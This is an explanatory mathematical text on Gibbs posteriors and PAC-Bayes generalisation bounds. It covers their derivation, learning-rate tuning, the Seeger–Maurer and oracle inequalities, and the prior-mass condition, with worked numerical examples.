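# Gibbs posteriors, PAC-Bayes bounds and the prior-mass condition

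## Risk, priors and the Gibbs posterior

A Gibbs posterior is a probability distribution over the hypotheses that a learning method can choose from. It starts from a prior, a set of weights fixed before the data arrived, and shifts weight towards the hypotheses that fit the training data well. PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems about how well predictions from such distributions do on new data, and they help show when a good fit to the training data leads to good predictions. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a kind of guarantee, dating back to Leslie Valiant in 1984, that the error is small with high probability. "Bayes" refers to the resemblance with Bayesian statistics, which also turns a prior into a posterior.

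### Loss and risk

A hypothesis θ is one candidate rule for making predictions, such as one setting of the coefficients in a regression or of the weights in a neural network. Write Θ for the set of all candidates. A loss ℓ(θ, x) scores how badly θ does on a data point x. For a classifier the usual choice is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one (the 0–1 loss), and for a numerical forecast it is often the squared error. The training data x_1, …, x_n are independent draws from an unknown distribution P. Two averages of the loss matter:

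R(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, x)], with x a new draw from P

R_n(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, x_i), over the n training points

R is the risk, and R_n is the training loss, or empirical risk. We can't compute R because P is unknown. If θ* has the lowest risk in Θ, the excess risk of θ is R(θ) − R(θ*), the part of its risk that choosing θ* instead would remove. R(θ*) comes from noise and the limits of Θ, and more data does not reduce it.

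Estimating a mean makes all of this explicit. Let each x be a point in the cube [−1,1]^d, let θ be a point in the same cube that serves as a guess at the next x, and let the loss be ||x−θ||²/(4d). Two points of the cube are never more than 2√d apart, so the loss lies between 0 and 1. Write θ* for the mean of x. Expanding the square around θ* produces a cross term that averages to zero, which leaves

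R(θ) = ||θ−θ*||²/(4d) + E||x−θ*||²/(4d).

The last term does not depend on θ, so the mean θ* is the best hypothesis, and the excess risk of θ is ||θ−θ*||²/(4d). The same algebra on the training sample gives R_n(θ) = ||θ−x̄||²/(4d) plus a constant, where x̄ is the sample mean. The training loss therefore has the same shape as the risk but is minimized at x̄ instead of θ*.

The gap between fit and prediction is easy to see in this example but hard to determine in general. If someone picks a hypothesis θ before seeing the data, R_n(θ) is an average of n independent terms. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, then shows that the risk exceeds the training loss by more than √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. This guarantee doesn't cover a hypothesis picked for its low training loss, since the search favours candidates that did well by luck. In *User-friendly introduction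 to PAC-Bayes bounds*, Alquier (2021) shows that when Θ holds M hypotheses, replacing log(1/δ) with log(M/δ) accounts for the search. With 100 classifiers, 1,000 examples and a best training error of 0.26, the guarantee at 95% confidence is an error rate of at most 0.322. Alquier also considers networks with 10,000 inputs, 100 hidden units and weights that can only be +1 or −1. There are 2^1,000,100 of them, so even one that makes no mistakes on 10,000 training examples gets a bound of about 5.9, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the weights are real numbers, M is infinite and this method gives no guarantee.

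### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the count with a distance between two distributions. One is the prior π, a distribution over Θ that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, but here π need not express anyone's beliefs. McAllester (2003) stresses in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* that the guarantees hold whether or not the prior is in any sense true. A badly placed prior only makes them weaker. In the cube example, π is the uniform distribution on [−1,1]^d.

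A posterior ρ is any distribution over Θ that may depend on the data. It need not come from Bayes' rule. A uniform distribution on a small box around the best-fitting hypothesis counts, and so does a distribution that puts all its mass on one point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far ρ has moved from π:

KL(ρ||π) = ∫ log (dρ/dπ)(θ) ρ(dθ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π) is the average, under ρ, of the log of the density ratio. It is never negative, it is zero only when ρ = π, and it is infinite if ρ puts mass where π puts none. *PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2025) gives a useful special case: if π is uniform on a region A and ρ is uniform on a smaller region B inside it, the divergence is log(volume of A / volume of B). For example, the uniform distribution on a box that extends 0.1 to either side of the cube's centre in every coordinate has divergence d·log 10 from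 the uniform prior on the cube, or about 23 when d = 10.

As that box shrinks to a point, the divergence goes to infinity. A point mass therefore has infinite divergence from a continuous prior π, so the theory uses spread-out distributions. When Θ is finite, a point mass on θ has divergence log(1/π(θ)), which equals log M under a uniform prior. This recovers the earlier log M term as a special case.

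### The Gibbs posterior

Among all posteriors, one family has a special place. For a number λ > 0, the Gibbs posterior is

ρ_λ(dθ) = exp(−λR_n(θ)) π(dθ) / ∫ exp(−λR_n(ϑ)) π(dϑ).

The denominator only makes the total probability equal to 1. λ is the learning rate, which is unrelated to the step size of the same name in gradient descent. Suppose two hypotheses have equal prior weight and training losses of 0.20 and 0.25. The one with the lower loss gets 1.65 times the posterior weight of the other at λ = 10 and 148 times at λ = 100.

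*A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning* (Guedj, 2019) describes the Gibbs posterior at the two extremes of λ. At λ = 0 the loss has no effect and the posterior equals the prior. As λ tends to infinity, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest training loss, and the method becomes empirical risk minimisation. The name and the mathematics come from statistical mechanics, where a Gibbs measure describes a system of particles with a given energy at a given temperature. The training loss corresponds to the energy and λ to the inverse temperature. In the cube example, ρ_λ is a Gaussian centred on the sample mean x̄ with variance 2d/λ in each coordinate, truncated to the cube.

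PAC-Bayes uses an exponential of the loss, rather than some other decreasing function, because the resulting ρ_λ minimises E_ρ[R_n(θ)] + KL(ρ||π)/λ over all distributions ρ, and this sum is the part of a standard risk bound that depends on ρ. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derive the same formula without using a risk bound. They want a rational way to update beliefs about, say, a median, without modelling the whole data distribution. Their update minimises the sum of expected loss and a divergence from the prior, and they require that updating on x_1 and then on x_2 give the same answer as updating on both together. They prove that the divergence must then be KL, which gives the exponential form.

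Neither argument determines λ. Doubling the loss doesn't change which hypothesis is best, but it changes the Gibbs posterior exactly as doubling λ would. Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, point out that the data carry no direct information about the learning rate, so one cannot give it a prior and update it like any other parameter. They also don't consider coherence a sufficient reason to use a Gibbs posterior. They judge it by its behaviour over repeated samples, which is the kind of behaviour a risk bound describes.

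### Bayesian inference as a special case

Suppose each hypothesis is itself a probability distribution with density p_θ, and take the log loss, ℓ(θ, x) = −log p_θ(x). Then nR_n(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_i), and therefore

exp(−nR_n(θ)) = p_θ(x_1) · p_θ(x_2) ⋯ p_θ(x_n).

The right-hand side is the likelihood. With λ = n, the Gibbs posterior is the prior times the likelihood, normalized, which is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. With λ = αn for 0 < α < 1, the likelihood is raised to the power α. Statisticians call this the fractional or tempered posterior, and it gives the data less weight relative to the prior than Bayes' rule does.

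Under the log loss, the risk R(θ) equals the KL divergence of the true distribution P from p_θ, up to a constant. A model is well-specified if some θ in it gives P exactly, and misspecified otherwise. In a misspecified model, θ* gives the member closest to P in KL divergence, and λ = n is no longer a special choice. Alquier's tutorial cites Peter Grünwald's result that in some settings the Bayes posterior fails to converge to the right answer however much data there is, while a fractional posterior with small enough α succeeds. The log loss is also usually unbounded, so the simplest PAC-Bayes bounds do not cover it.

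The cube example shows how much the scale of the loss matters. Up to a constant, ||x−θ||²/(4d) is the log loss of a Gaussian with variance 2d in each coordinate. So λ = n gives the Bayes posterior for a model with far more variance than the data can have, since a coordinate confined to [−1,1] has variance at most 1. The Bayes posterior for a Gaussian with unit variance requires λ = 2dn.

### One draw or an average

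Given a posterior ρ over hypotheses, the randomised predictor draws a hypothesis from ρ for each prediction, and its risk is the average E_ρ[R(θ)]. The averaged predictor takes the ρ-weighted average of all hypotheses' predictions. PAC-Bayes bounds apply most directly to the randomised predictor.

If the loss is convex in the prediction, as the squared loss is, the averaged predictor's risk is at most E_ρ[R(θ)] by Jensen's inequality. For the squared loss, the gap equals the variance of the predictions under ρ, in the units of the loss. In the cube example, ignoring the cut-off at the faces, the averaged predictor under ρ_λ is the sample mean x̄ for every λ. The randomised predictor's risk is higher by d/(2λ), which is 0.005 for d = 10 and λ = 1,000. Under the log loss, averaging the densities p_θ over the Bayes posterior gives the usual Bayesian predictive distribution.

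With the 0–1 loss, where averaging means taking a majority vote, the inequality can be reversed. Suppose three classifiers have equal weight and on every input exactly two of them are wrong. The randomised predictor is then wrong with probability 2/3, while the majority vote is always wrong. McAllester nevertheless expected averaging to do better than a random draw in practice, and in 2003 he listed proving a better guarantee for averaging as an open problem.

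### Empirical bounds and oracle inequalities

Results about risk come in two forms with different uses, and McAllester sets both out for a countable set of hypotheses. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, every θ satisfies

R(θ) ≤ R_n(θ) + √[(log(1/π(θ)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n)].

This is an empirical bound. Everything on the right is available after training, so a learner can report a guarantee together with its chosen hypothesis, even if it searched only part of Θ. Now let θ̂ be the hypothesis that minimises the right-hand side. The same proof method gives, again with probability at least 1 − δ,

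R(θ̂) ≤ min over θ of { R(θ) + √[2(log(1/π(θ)) + log(2/δ)) / n] }.

This bound is an oracle inequality, which compares θ̂ with the best trade-off available to someone who knew R, so nobody can evaluate it on real data. It does provide a rate. If θ* has prior weight 1/M, the excess risk of θ̂ is at most √(2·log(2M/δ)/n), which falls like 1/√n. An empirical guarantee of 0.322 does not show whether a larger sample would lower it or whether the hypotheses are no better than that. Empirical bounds are still useful in theory, since Alquier's tutorial derives oracle inequalities from them.

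Neither formula works for a continuous prior, because π(θ) = 0 for every θ. The KL divergence then replaces log(1/π(θ)), and the rate depends on how much prior probability lies close to θ*. In the cube example, the hypotheses with excess risk at most r are the points of the cube within distance 2√(dr) of θ*.

### Origins

Shawe-Taylor and Williamson gave the first Bayesian PAC guarantee in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (1997). In *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Shawe-Taylor describes it as a bound that used the volume of a sphere inside the version space, the set of hypotheses that make no training errors. McAllester proved bounds for a general prior in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998) and extended them in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999). His 2003 paper showed that, for finitely many hypotheses, a Gibbs distribution minimises his bound. Those bounds were all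 empirical. Alquier credits the first PAC-Bayes oracle inequalities to Olivier Catoni, who circulated a preprint on adaptive classification in 2003 and later developed the statistical-mechanics view at length in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007). Tong Zhang reached similar results from information theory. His *Localized Upper and Lower Bounds for Some Estimation Problems* (2005) proved upper bounds for the Gibbs posterior and lower bounds for all estimators, and the two match in various problems. His *Information-theoretic upper and lower bounds for statistical estimation* (2006) derived the upper bounds from a single exponential inequality. Bissiri and colleagues brought the Gibbs posterior to Bayesian statisticians with their paper on belief updating, published in a journal in 2016. They call PAC-Bayes complementary to their work, but object that minimising an upper bound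 on risk does not by itself justify treating the minimiser as a belief.

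## How a PAC-Bayes bound is derived

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for one hypothesis picked before seeing the data. A PAC-Bayes bound extends it to every distribution over hypotheses, including one that a learner picks after a long search through the data. The version that is easiest to prove comes from Catoni's 2003 preprint. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the analyst fixes the prior π, the learning rate λ > 0 and the failure probability δ before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, every posterior ρ satisfies

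E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R_n] + λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ||π) + log(1/δ))/λ.

E_ρ[R] is the risk of the randomised predictor, and E_ρ[R_n] is its average training loss. The term λ/(8n) accounts for chance variation in the training loss. The last term grows as ρ moves away from the prior.

### The proof

The argument has four steps, which Alquier sets out in full. Write E_S for the average over training samples.

1. Hoeffding's lemma controls one hypothesis. If a random variable U has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, then E[exp(tU)] ≤ exp(t²/8) for every t. For a fixed θ, each difference R(θ) − ℓ(θ, x_i) is such a variable, and λ(R(θ) − R_n(θ)) is λ/n times the sum of all n of them. The x_i are independent, so the average of the product of exponentials is the product of their averages. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/(8n²)), and n of them give

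   E_S[exp(λ(R(θ) − R_n(θ)))] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

2. The right-hand side is the same for every θ, so the inequality still holds after averaging over θ under the prior. Exchanging the two averages, which Fubini's theorem allows for positive quantities, gives

   E_S[ E_π[exp(λ(R(θ) − R_n(θ)))] ] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

3. The Donsker–Varadhan formula brings in the posteriors. For any bounded function h on Θ,

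   log E_π[exp(h(θ))] = sup over ρ of { E_ρ[h(θ)] − KL(ρ||π) }.

   With h = λ(R − R_n), the inequality from step 2 becomes

   E_S[ exp( sup over ρ of { λE_ρ[R − R_n] − KL(ρ||π) } ) ] ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)).

4. Markov's inequality turns the average into a probability. A positive random variable exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the supremum is at most λ²/(8n) + log(1/δ). Dividing by λ and moving E_ρ[R_n] to the right gives the bound.

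The formula in step 3 has a short proof. Let π_h be the distribution whose density with respect to π is exp(h(θ))/E_π[exp(h)]. The log density ratio of ρ to π_h is the log density ratio of ρ to π, minus h(θ), plus log E_π[exp(h)]. Averaging under ρ gives

KL(ρ||π_h) = KL(ρ||π) − E_ρ[h] + log E_π[exp(h)].

The left side is never negative and is zero only when ρ = π_h. Hence E_ρ[h] − KL(ρ||π) is at most log E_π[exp(h)], with equality when ρ = π_h. Alquier traces the result for finite Θ to Kullback and the general case to Donsker and Varadhan.

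Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, proves the inequality half from Jensen's inequality and calls it the change of measure inequality. An average under ρ is hard to control because ρ depends on the same data as R_n. The inequality replaces it with an average under π, which is easy to control, and adds a KL divergence term.

### Where the prior must not depend on the data

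Step 2 requires a prior fixed before seeing the data. If π depended on the sample, we could not swap E_S and E_π, and the lemma for a single fixed θ would no longer bound the double average. In *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) prove that the change of measure and Markov's inequality work for any prior, any loss and any kind of data. The assumptions of a data-free prior, a bounded loss and independent examples are needed only to bound the double average, which they call the exponential moment. Bounding it another way, for a heavy-tailed loss or a data-dependent prior, still gives a PAC-Bayes bound.

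Without such a substitute, the formula can fail badly. As an extreme case, let the labels be fair coin flips unrelated to the inputs, let no input ever repeat, and let Θ contain functions that memorise any finite list of examples. After 1,000 examples, the memorising hypothesis has a training error of 0 and a risk of 1/2. If an analyst then declared the "prior" π to be a point mass on that hypothesis and took ρ = π, the KL divergence would be 0, and with λ = 155 and δ = 0.05 the formula would give an upper bound of 0.039 on the risk. The bound fails because the derivation uses Hoeffding's lemma to cap the exponential moment at about exp(3), but here the moment equals exp(77.5).

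### Why one bound covers every posterior

Catoni stresses that the supremum over ρ is inside the average over samples. The proof applies Markov's inequality only once, to the random variable E_π[exp(λ(R − R_n))], which does not depend on ρ. The Donsker–Varadhan formula then holds for every ρ with certainty. The bound therefore holds for all posteriors simultaneously, except on a single set of samples with probability at most δ. A learner can compute the bound for many posteriors and report the smallest value at the original confidence level.

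Seldin compares this with Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, a classical approach that measures the richness of the whole hypothesis class. He likens the classical approach to a buffet where customers pay a fixed price at the door, and PAC-Bayes to one where they pay on the way out for what they took. A learner that ignores the data and keeps ρ = π has zero divergence, so its guarantee is the same as for a single hypothesis chosen in advance.

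The bound concerns the average risk over draws from ρ. Someone who draws a single θ and keeps it for all later predictions needs a variant. Alquier shows that for any one rule for turning data into a posterior, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

R(θ) ≤ R_n(θ) + λ/(8n) + (log (dρ/dπ)(θ) + log(1/δ))/λ.

The log density ratio at the drawn θ replaces its average under ρ. This guarantee holds for one rule for choosing ρ at a time, because the probability now includes the draw of θ, which depends on ρ.

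### The Gibbs posterior minimises the bound

For a fixed λ, only E_ρ[R_n] + KL(ρ||π)/λ depends on ρ. Setting h = −λR_n in the identity that proved the Donsker–Varadhan formula makes π_h the Gibbs posterior ρ_λ, and rearranging gives

E_ρ[R_n] + KL(ρ||π)/λ = −(1/λ) log Z_λ + KL(ρ||ρ_λ)/λ, with Z_λ = E_π[exp(−λR_n(θ))].

Z_λ is the constant that normalises the Gibbs posterior. Physicists call it the partition function, and they call −(1/λ) log Z_λ the free energy. Since KL(ρ||ρ_λ) is zero only at ρ = ρ_λ, the Gibbs posterior is the unique minimiser, and its guarantee is

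E_{ρ_λ}[R] ≤ −(1/λ) log Z_λ + λ/(8n) + log(1/δ)/λ.

A single draw from the Gibbs posterior has the same guarantee. The log density ratio of ρ_λ to π at θ is −λR_n(θ) − log Z_λ, so the training loss of the drawn hypothesis cancels in the bound.

The identity also shows that replacing ρ_λ with another posterior ρ increases the bound by exactly KL(ρ||ρ_λ)/λ. Sampling from ρ_λ can be hard, and a common substitute is a variational approximation, the Gaussian distribution that makes the bound smallest. The bound is still valid for this Gaussian because it holds for every ρ.

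In the earlier cube example, take d = 10, n = 10,000 and λ = 1,000, with the sample mean well inside the cube. The free energy exceeds the smallest training loss by about (d/(2λ))·log(λ/(3.14d)), or 0.017. Of this, 0.005 is the extra training loss from spreading ρ_λ around the sample mean, and 0.012 is KL(ρ_λ||π)/λ. At δ = 0.05, the other two terms of the bound add 0.0125 and 0.003, so the risk of the randomised predictor is at most the smallest training loss plus 0.033.

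Because Z_λ is an average under the prior, one can estimate it without sampling from the posterior. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) uses it to judge whether features available only during training, such as biopsy results for an image classifier, are worth having. The paper compares log Z_λ with and without the extra features, and the larger value gives the smaller upper bound on the risk. In tests on Gaussian mixtures and Gaussian process classifiers, the difference in log Z_λ tracked the gain in test performance. However, a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller risk.

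### Finite classes and the union bound

When Θ holds M hypotheses, the KL term for a point mass on θ is log(1/π(θ)), and Catoni's bound becomes, for every θ at once,

R(θ) ≤ R_n(θ) + λ/(8n) + (log(1/π(θ)) + log(1/δ))/λ.

Under a uniform prior the last term is log(M/δ)/λ. Setting λ = √(8n·log(M/δ)) minimises the sum of the two penalty terms and gives the bound R_n(θ) + √(log(M/δ)/(2n)), which is the same as the union-bound guarantee. For the 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples considered earlier, λ is about 247 and the certified error is again 0.322.

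The proofs also match. For a point-mass posterior, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality reduces to the fact that a sum of positive terms Σ π(θ)exp(h(θ)) is at least as large as any one of them. The PAC-Bayes proof uses this fact where the other proof uses the union bound.

Spreading the posterior over several classifiers can give a better bound than a point mass. Suppose ten of the 100 classifiers tie for the lowest training error of 0.26. A point mass on one of them has divergence log 100, or 4.6, while the uniform distribution on all ten has the same training error and divergence log 10, or 2.3. With λ still at 247, the certified error falls from 0.322 to 0.312. Seldin describes this as avoiding selection when there is no reason in the data to select.

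The same calculation applies to a choice between models, each with its own continuous parameters. Model j has prior weight p(j) and its own prior π_j. A posterior ρ that puts all its mass on model j has divergence KL(ρ||π_j) + log(1/p(j)) from the combined prior. Choosing among ten equally weighted models adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the divergence.

### Choosing the learning rate

For a given ρ, the bound is smallest at λ = √(8n(KL(ρ||π) + log(1/δ))). If π is uniform on a finite class of M hypotheses and ρ is a point mass, the divergence is log M whichever hypothesis the learner picks, so the analyst can compute the best λ before seeing the data. In general, the divergence depends on ρ, which depends on the data, so the best λ also depends on the data.

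The theorem does not allow λ to depend on the data. Markov's inequality limits the probability of failure to δ for each fixed λ, but the bound can fail on different samples for different values of λ. If a learner computes the bound for ten values at δ = 0.05 and reports the smallest, the proof only limits the probability that the reported bound fails to 0.5.

The simplest correction is to fix a finite grid of λ values in advance and divide δ among them. The bound then holds for every λ on the grid and every ρ at once, with log(1/δ) replaced by log(K/δ) for a grid of K values. For n = 10,000, a grid of all integers from 1 to n adds log 10,000, or 9.2, to the numerator. A geometric grid 1, e, e², …, e⁹ has only ten values and adds 2.3. Any λ within its range is within a factor of 1.65 of a grid point, which raises the sum of the two penalty terms by at most 13%. In the cube example, using the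 grid value e⁷ ≈ 1,097 with this correction gives a certificate of 0.035 above the smallest training loss, compared with 0.033 for a λ fixed at 1,000.

Alquier points out that a poor choice of λ does more harm to a Gibbs posterior than to empirical risk minimisation. In empirical risk minimisation, λ appears only in the analysis, so a bad value loosens the bound but leaves the predictor unchanged. A Gibbs posterior itself depends on λ, so if the bound is loose, the λ that minimises it may give a posterior that predicts badly.

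### The McAllester and Seeger–Maurer bounds

Other bounds have no λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ,

E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R_n] + √( (KL(ρ||π) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

This is McAllester's square-root form, with better constants than his 1999 version. If λ could be optimized for each ρ, Catoni's bound would have the same form, but with log(1/δ) in place of log(2√n/δ).

The square-root form follows from a stronger result that measures the gap between training loss and risk differently. For two probabilities q and p, let

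kl(q||p) = q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−p)),

the KL divergence between two biased coins. The Seeger–Maurer bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ,

kl(E_ρ[R_n] || E_ρ[R]) ≤ (KL(ρ||π) + log(2√n/δ)) / n.

The proof follows the same four steps with h(θ) = n·kl(R_n(θ)||R(θ)) in place of λ(R(θ) − R_n(θ)). It uses the inequality E_S[exp(h(θ))] ≤ 2√n instead of Hoeffding's lemma. Since kl is convex, the kl of the two averages is at most the average of the kl, which gives the stated form. Seeger's 2002 version had log((n+1)/δ) on the right. Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, tightened the bound on the exponential moment and halved the logarithmic dependence on n. At n = 10,000, this reduces the term that depends on n from 9.2 to 5.3.

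Pinsker's inequality, kl(q||p) ≥ 2(p−q)², then gives McAllester's square-root form. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026), for example, derives it from the Seeger–Maurer bound this way. The Seeger–Maurer bound is always at least as tight as McAllester's, but using it requires finding numerically the largest risk p that satisfies it.

The difference matters most when the training error is small. For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 50, the certified risks are:

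| Training error | Square-root form | Seeger–Maurer bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.006 |
| 0.02 | 0.074 | 0.039 |
| 0.25 | 0.304 | 0.299 |

The square-root form adds 0.054 whatever the training error. But the error count of a classifier that is almost always right varies much less than that of one that is right three times in four, and kl takes this into account. Writing B for the right-hand side of the Seeger–Maurer bound, Seldin gives an explicit upper bound that shows the pattern:

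E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R_n] + √(2B·E_ρ[R_n]) + 2B.

When the training error is near zero, the gap shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. The explicit version is somewhat looser, giving 0.047 instead of 0.039 in the middle row of the table.

Rivasplata and colleagues present all these results as choices of one convex function that compares risk with training loss. Each choice needs its own bound on the exponential moment. In his 2007 monograph, Catoni kept the exact exponential moment of a 0–1 loss instead of Hoeffding's approximation, which gives

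E_ρ[R] ≤ [1 − exp(−(λE_ρ[R_n] + KL(ρ||π) + log(1/δ))/n)] / [1 − exp(−λ/n)].

For one hypothesis fixed in advance, with 1,000 examples, a training error of 0.2 and 99% confidence, he obtains a risk of at most 0.2402, compared with 0.248 from Hoeffding's inequality. His bound increases with the same sum of training loss and divergence as before, so the Gibbs posterior minimises it too.

The Seeger–Maurer bound also offers another way to tune λ. Seldin derives from it an inequality that holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ and all λ between 0 and 2n at once:

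E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[R_n]/(1 − λ/(2n)) + (KL(ρ||π) + log(2√n/δ)) / (λ(1 − λ/(2n))).

With this bound, a learner can choose λ after seeing the data, without a grid. For a fixed λ the best ρ is again the Gibbs posterior, and for a fixed ρ a formula gives the best λ. Alternating between the two never raises the bound, but it can stop short of the global minimum because the right-hand side is not jointly convex in ρ and λ. In the middle row of the table, the best λ gives 0.042.

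These refinements made certificates for neural networks possible. Alquier recounts that in 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used Seeger's bound to certify error rates between 0.16 and 0.22 for networks that classify handwritten digits, whose actual error was about 0.03. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later certified an error rate of 0.0279 for networks with a test error of 0.02. They built the prior from one part of the sample and evaluated the bound on the rest, so the prior was still independent of the examples in the bound.

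### The oracle inequality

The inequality at the end of step 3 also yields an oracle inequality if Jensen's inequality replaces Markov's. Since exp(E_S[X]) ≤ E_S[exp(X)], the supremum in step 3 is at most λ²/(8n) on average over samples. For the Gibbs posterior, which minimises the sum of training loss and weighted divergence, this gives

E_S[E_{ρ_λ}[R]] ≤ E_S[ inf over ρ of { E_ρ[R_n] + KL(ρ||π)/λ } ] + λ/(8n).

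The average of an infimum is at most the infimum of the averages. For a ρ that does not depend on the sample, the average of E_ρ[R_n] over samples is E_ρ[R]. Therefore

E_S[E_{ρ_λ}[R]] ≤ inf over ρ of { E_ρ[R] + KL(ρ||π)/λ } + λ/(8n).

With M hypotheses, n examples, a uniform prior and λ = √(8n·log M), the average risk of the Gibbs posterior exceeds the best risk in the class by at most √(log M/(2n)). For 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, this bound is about 0.048.

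A version that holds with high probability needs a second bound, on how far the training loss can exceed the risk, and its constants are larger. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_{ρ_λ}[R] ≤ inf over ρ of { E_ρ[R] + 2(KL(ρ||π) + log(2/δ))/λ } + λ/(4n).

For the same 100 classifiers at δ = 0.05, the best λ gives an excess risk of at most 0.129.

By the Donsker–Varadhan formula with h = −λR, the infimum in the average version equals −(1/λ) log E_π[exp(−λR(θ))]. In the cube example, with d = 10, n = 10,000 and λ = 1,000, this infimum is 0.017 above the best risk, and λ/(8n) adds 0.0125. The oracle inequality therefore bounds the average excess risk of the randomised predictor by 0.030, while the true value is about 0.005. The bound is loose partly because Hoeffding's lemma treats the training loss of each hypothesis separately. Hypotheses close to θ* have nearly the same loss as θ* on every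 example, so the difference between their training losses is far less noisy than either loss alone. Bernstein-type bounds use this to reduce the λ/(8n) term.

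## The prior-mass condition in parametric models

The oracle inequality for the Gibbs posterior ends in an infimum over all distributions ρ on Θ. To get a rate from it, we choose a particular ρ and work out its risk and its divergence from the prior. A good ρ concentrates on hypotheses with low risk, but the more it concentrates, the larger the divergence. Restricting the prior to nearly optimal hypotheses balances risk and divergence well enough to give the usual rates for models with a fixed number of parameters.

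### The restricted prior

Let B_r be the set of hypotheses whose excess risk is at most r. Let ρ_r be the prior restricted to B_r, which means that ρ_r(dθ) = π(dθ)/π(B_r) inside B_r and zero outside. Every hypothesis that ρ_r can draw has excess risk at most r, so its average risk is at most R(θ*) + r. Its density ratio to π equals 1/π(B_r) wherever ρ_r has any mass, so the average of the log ratio is that one constant:

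KL(ρ_r||π) = log(1/π(B_r)) = −log π(B_r).

This is an equality, whatever the shape of B_r. Putting ρ_r into the oracle inequality gives, for every r > 0,

E_S[E_{ρ_λ}[R]] − R(θ*) ≤ r + log(1/π(B_r))/λ + λ/(8n).

A small r keeps the first term low but shrinks B_r, which makes the second term large. The model affects the bound only through the prior probability of B_r. We use ρ_r only to bound the infimum and never compute it, because B_r depends on the unknown risk.

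Might a cleverer ρ do much better? The infimum equals −(1/λ) log E_π[exp(−λR(θ))], and the exponential of −λ times the excess risk is at most 1 inside B_r and at most exp(−λr) outside it. Therefore

E_π[exp(−λ(R(θ) − R(θ*)))] ≤ π(B_r) + exp(−λr).

If π(B_r) is below exp(−λr), the infimum is at least R(θ*) + r − (log 2)/λ. A small oracle bound therefore needs prior mass near the optimum. The predictor can still do better than the bound.

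Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, prove a similar converse for empirical bounds. For most bounds in the literature, the smallest value that any posterior can reach depends only on how the training loss is distributed under the prior. The average of that distribution is a poor guide to this value. In their example, the prior is uniform on two classifiers, one that makes no errors on 500 training examples and one that is wrong on half of them. The average training error under this prior is 0.25, yet with λ = 100 and δ = 0.05 Catoni's bound certifies a risk of 0.062. A prior that puts all its mass on a single classifier with training error 0.1 has a lower average but gives a weaker bound of 0.155.

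They also calculate how much prior mass a good certificate requires. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and δ = 0.035, Catoni's bound can certify an error of 1.5% only if the prior gives more than 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of its mass to classifiers with a training error below about 1.65%. A prior that guesses every label independently has a chance below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of producing such a classifier. Even a prior that sorts the images perfectly into 20 clusters and only labels the clusters at random reaches just 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰, which is still too little. This is why priors trained on part of the sample are popular. Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that most of the learning then happens while training the prior. In 13 of the 14 published cases they checked, an ordinary test on the held-out part gave a better guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound.

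### The condition and the rate it gives

To turn the trade-off into a rate, one needs to know how fast π(B_r) shrinks with r. Alquier's tutorial states the prior-mass condition as follows. There are constants c > 0, d_π > 0 and r_0 > 0 such that, for every r ≤ r_0,

π(B_r) ≥ (r/c)^d_π.

Khribch and Alquier (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors*, call the exponent d_π the Catoni dimension of the model with respect to the prior. It depends on both the model and the prior, so a different prior on the same Θ can have a different exponent.

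Under the condition, the first two terms of the trade-off are at most r + d_π log(c/r)/λ. The derivative in r is 1 − d_π/(λr), so the best choice is r = d_π/λ, which is allowed once λ ≥ d_π/r_0. Substituting it gives

E_S[E_{ρ_λ}[R]] − R(θ*) ≤ (d_π/λ) log(ecλ/d_π) + λ/(8n).

The best λ grows like √(n d_π log n), and the bound then falls like √(d_π log(n)/n). This rate holds on average over training samples for the randomised predictor, and for the averaged predictor too if the loss is convex in the prediction.

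The logarithm comes from the fixed prior. As n grows, r shrinks, and a prior with no atom at θ* gives B_r less and less mass, so the divergence grows like d_π log(1/r). *Gibbs posterior concentration rates under sub-exponential type losses* (2020) has the same difficulty in a different proof. Its general theorem requires the log of the prior mass near θ* to be at least −Cnε², where ε is the target distance from θ*. With ε = 1/√n this bound is constant, so the mass of a shrinking neighbourhood would have to stay above a fixed positive number, which is impossible without an atom at θ*. One can enlarge ε by a power of log n or use a finer argument that avoids the loss. For q parameters, the paper's finer theorem requires prior mass of order ε^q, which is r^(q/2) when r = ε².

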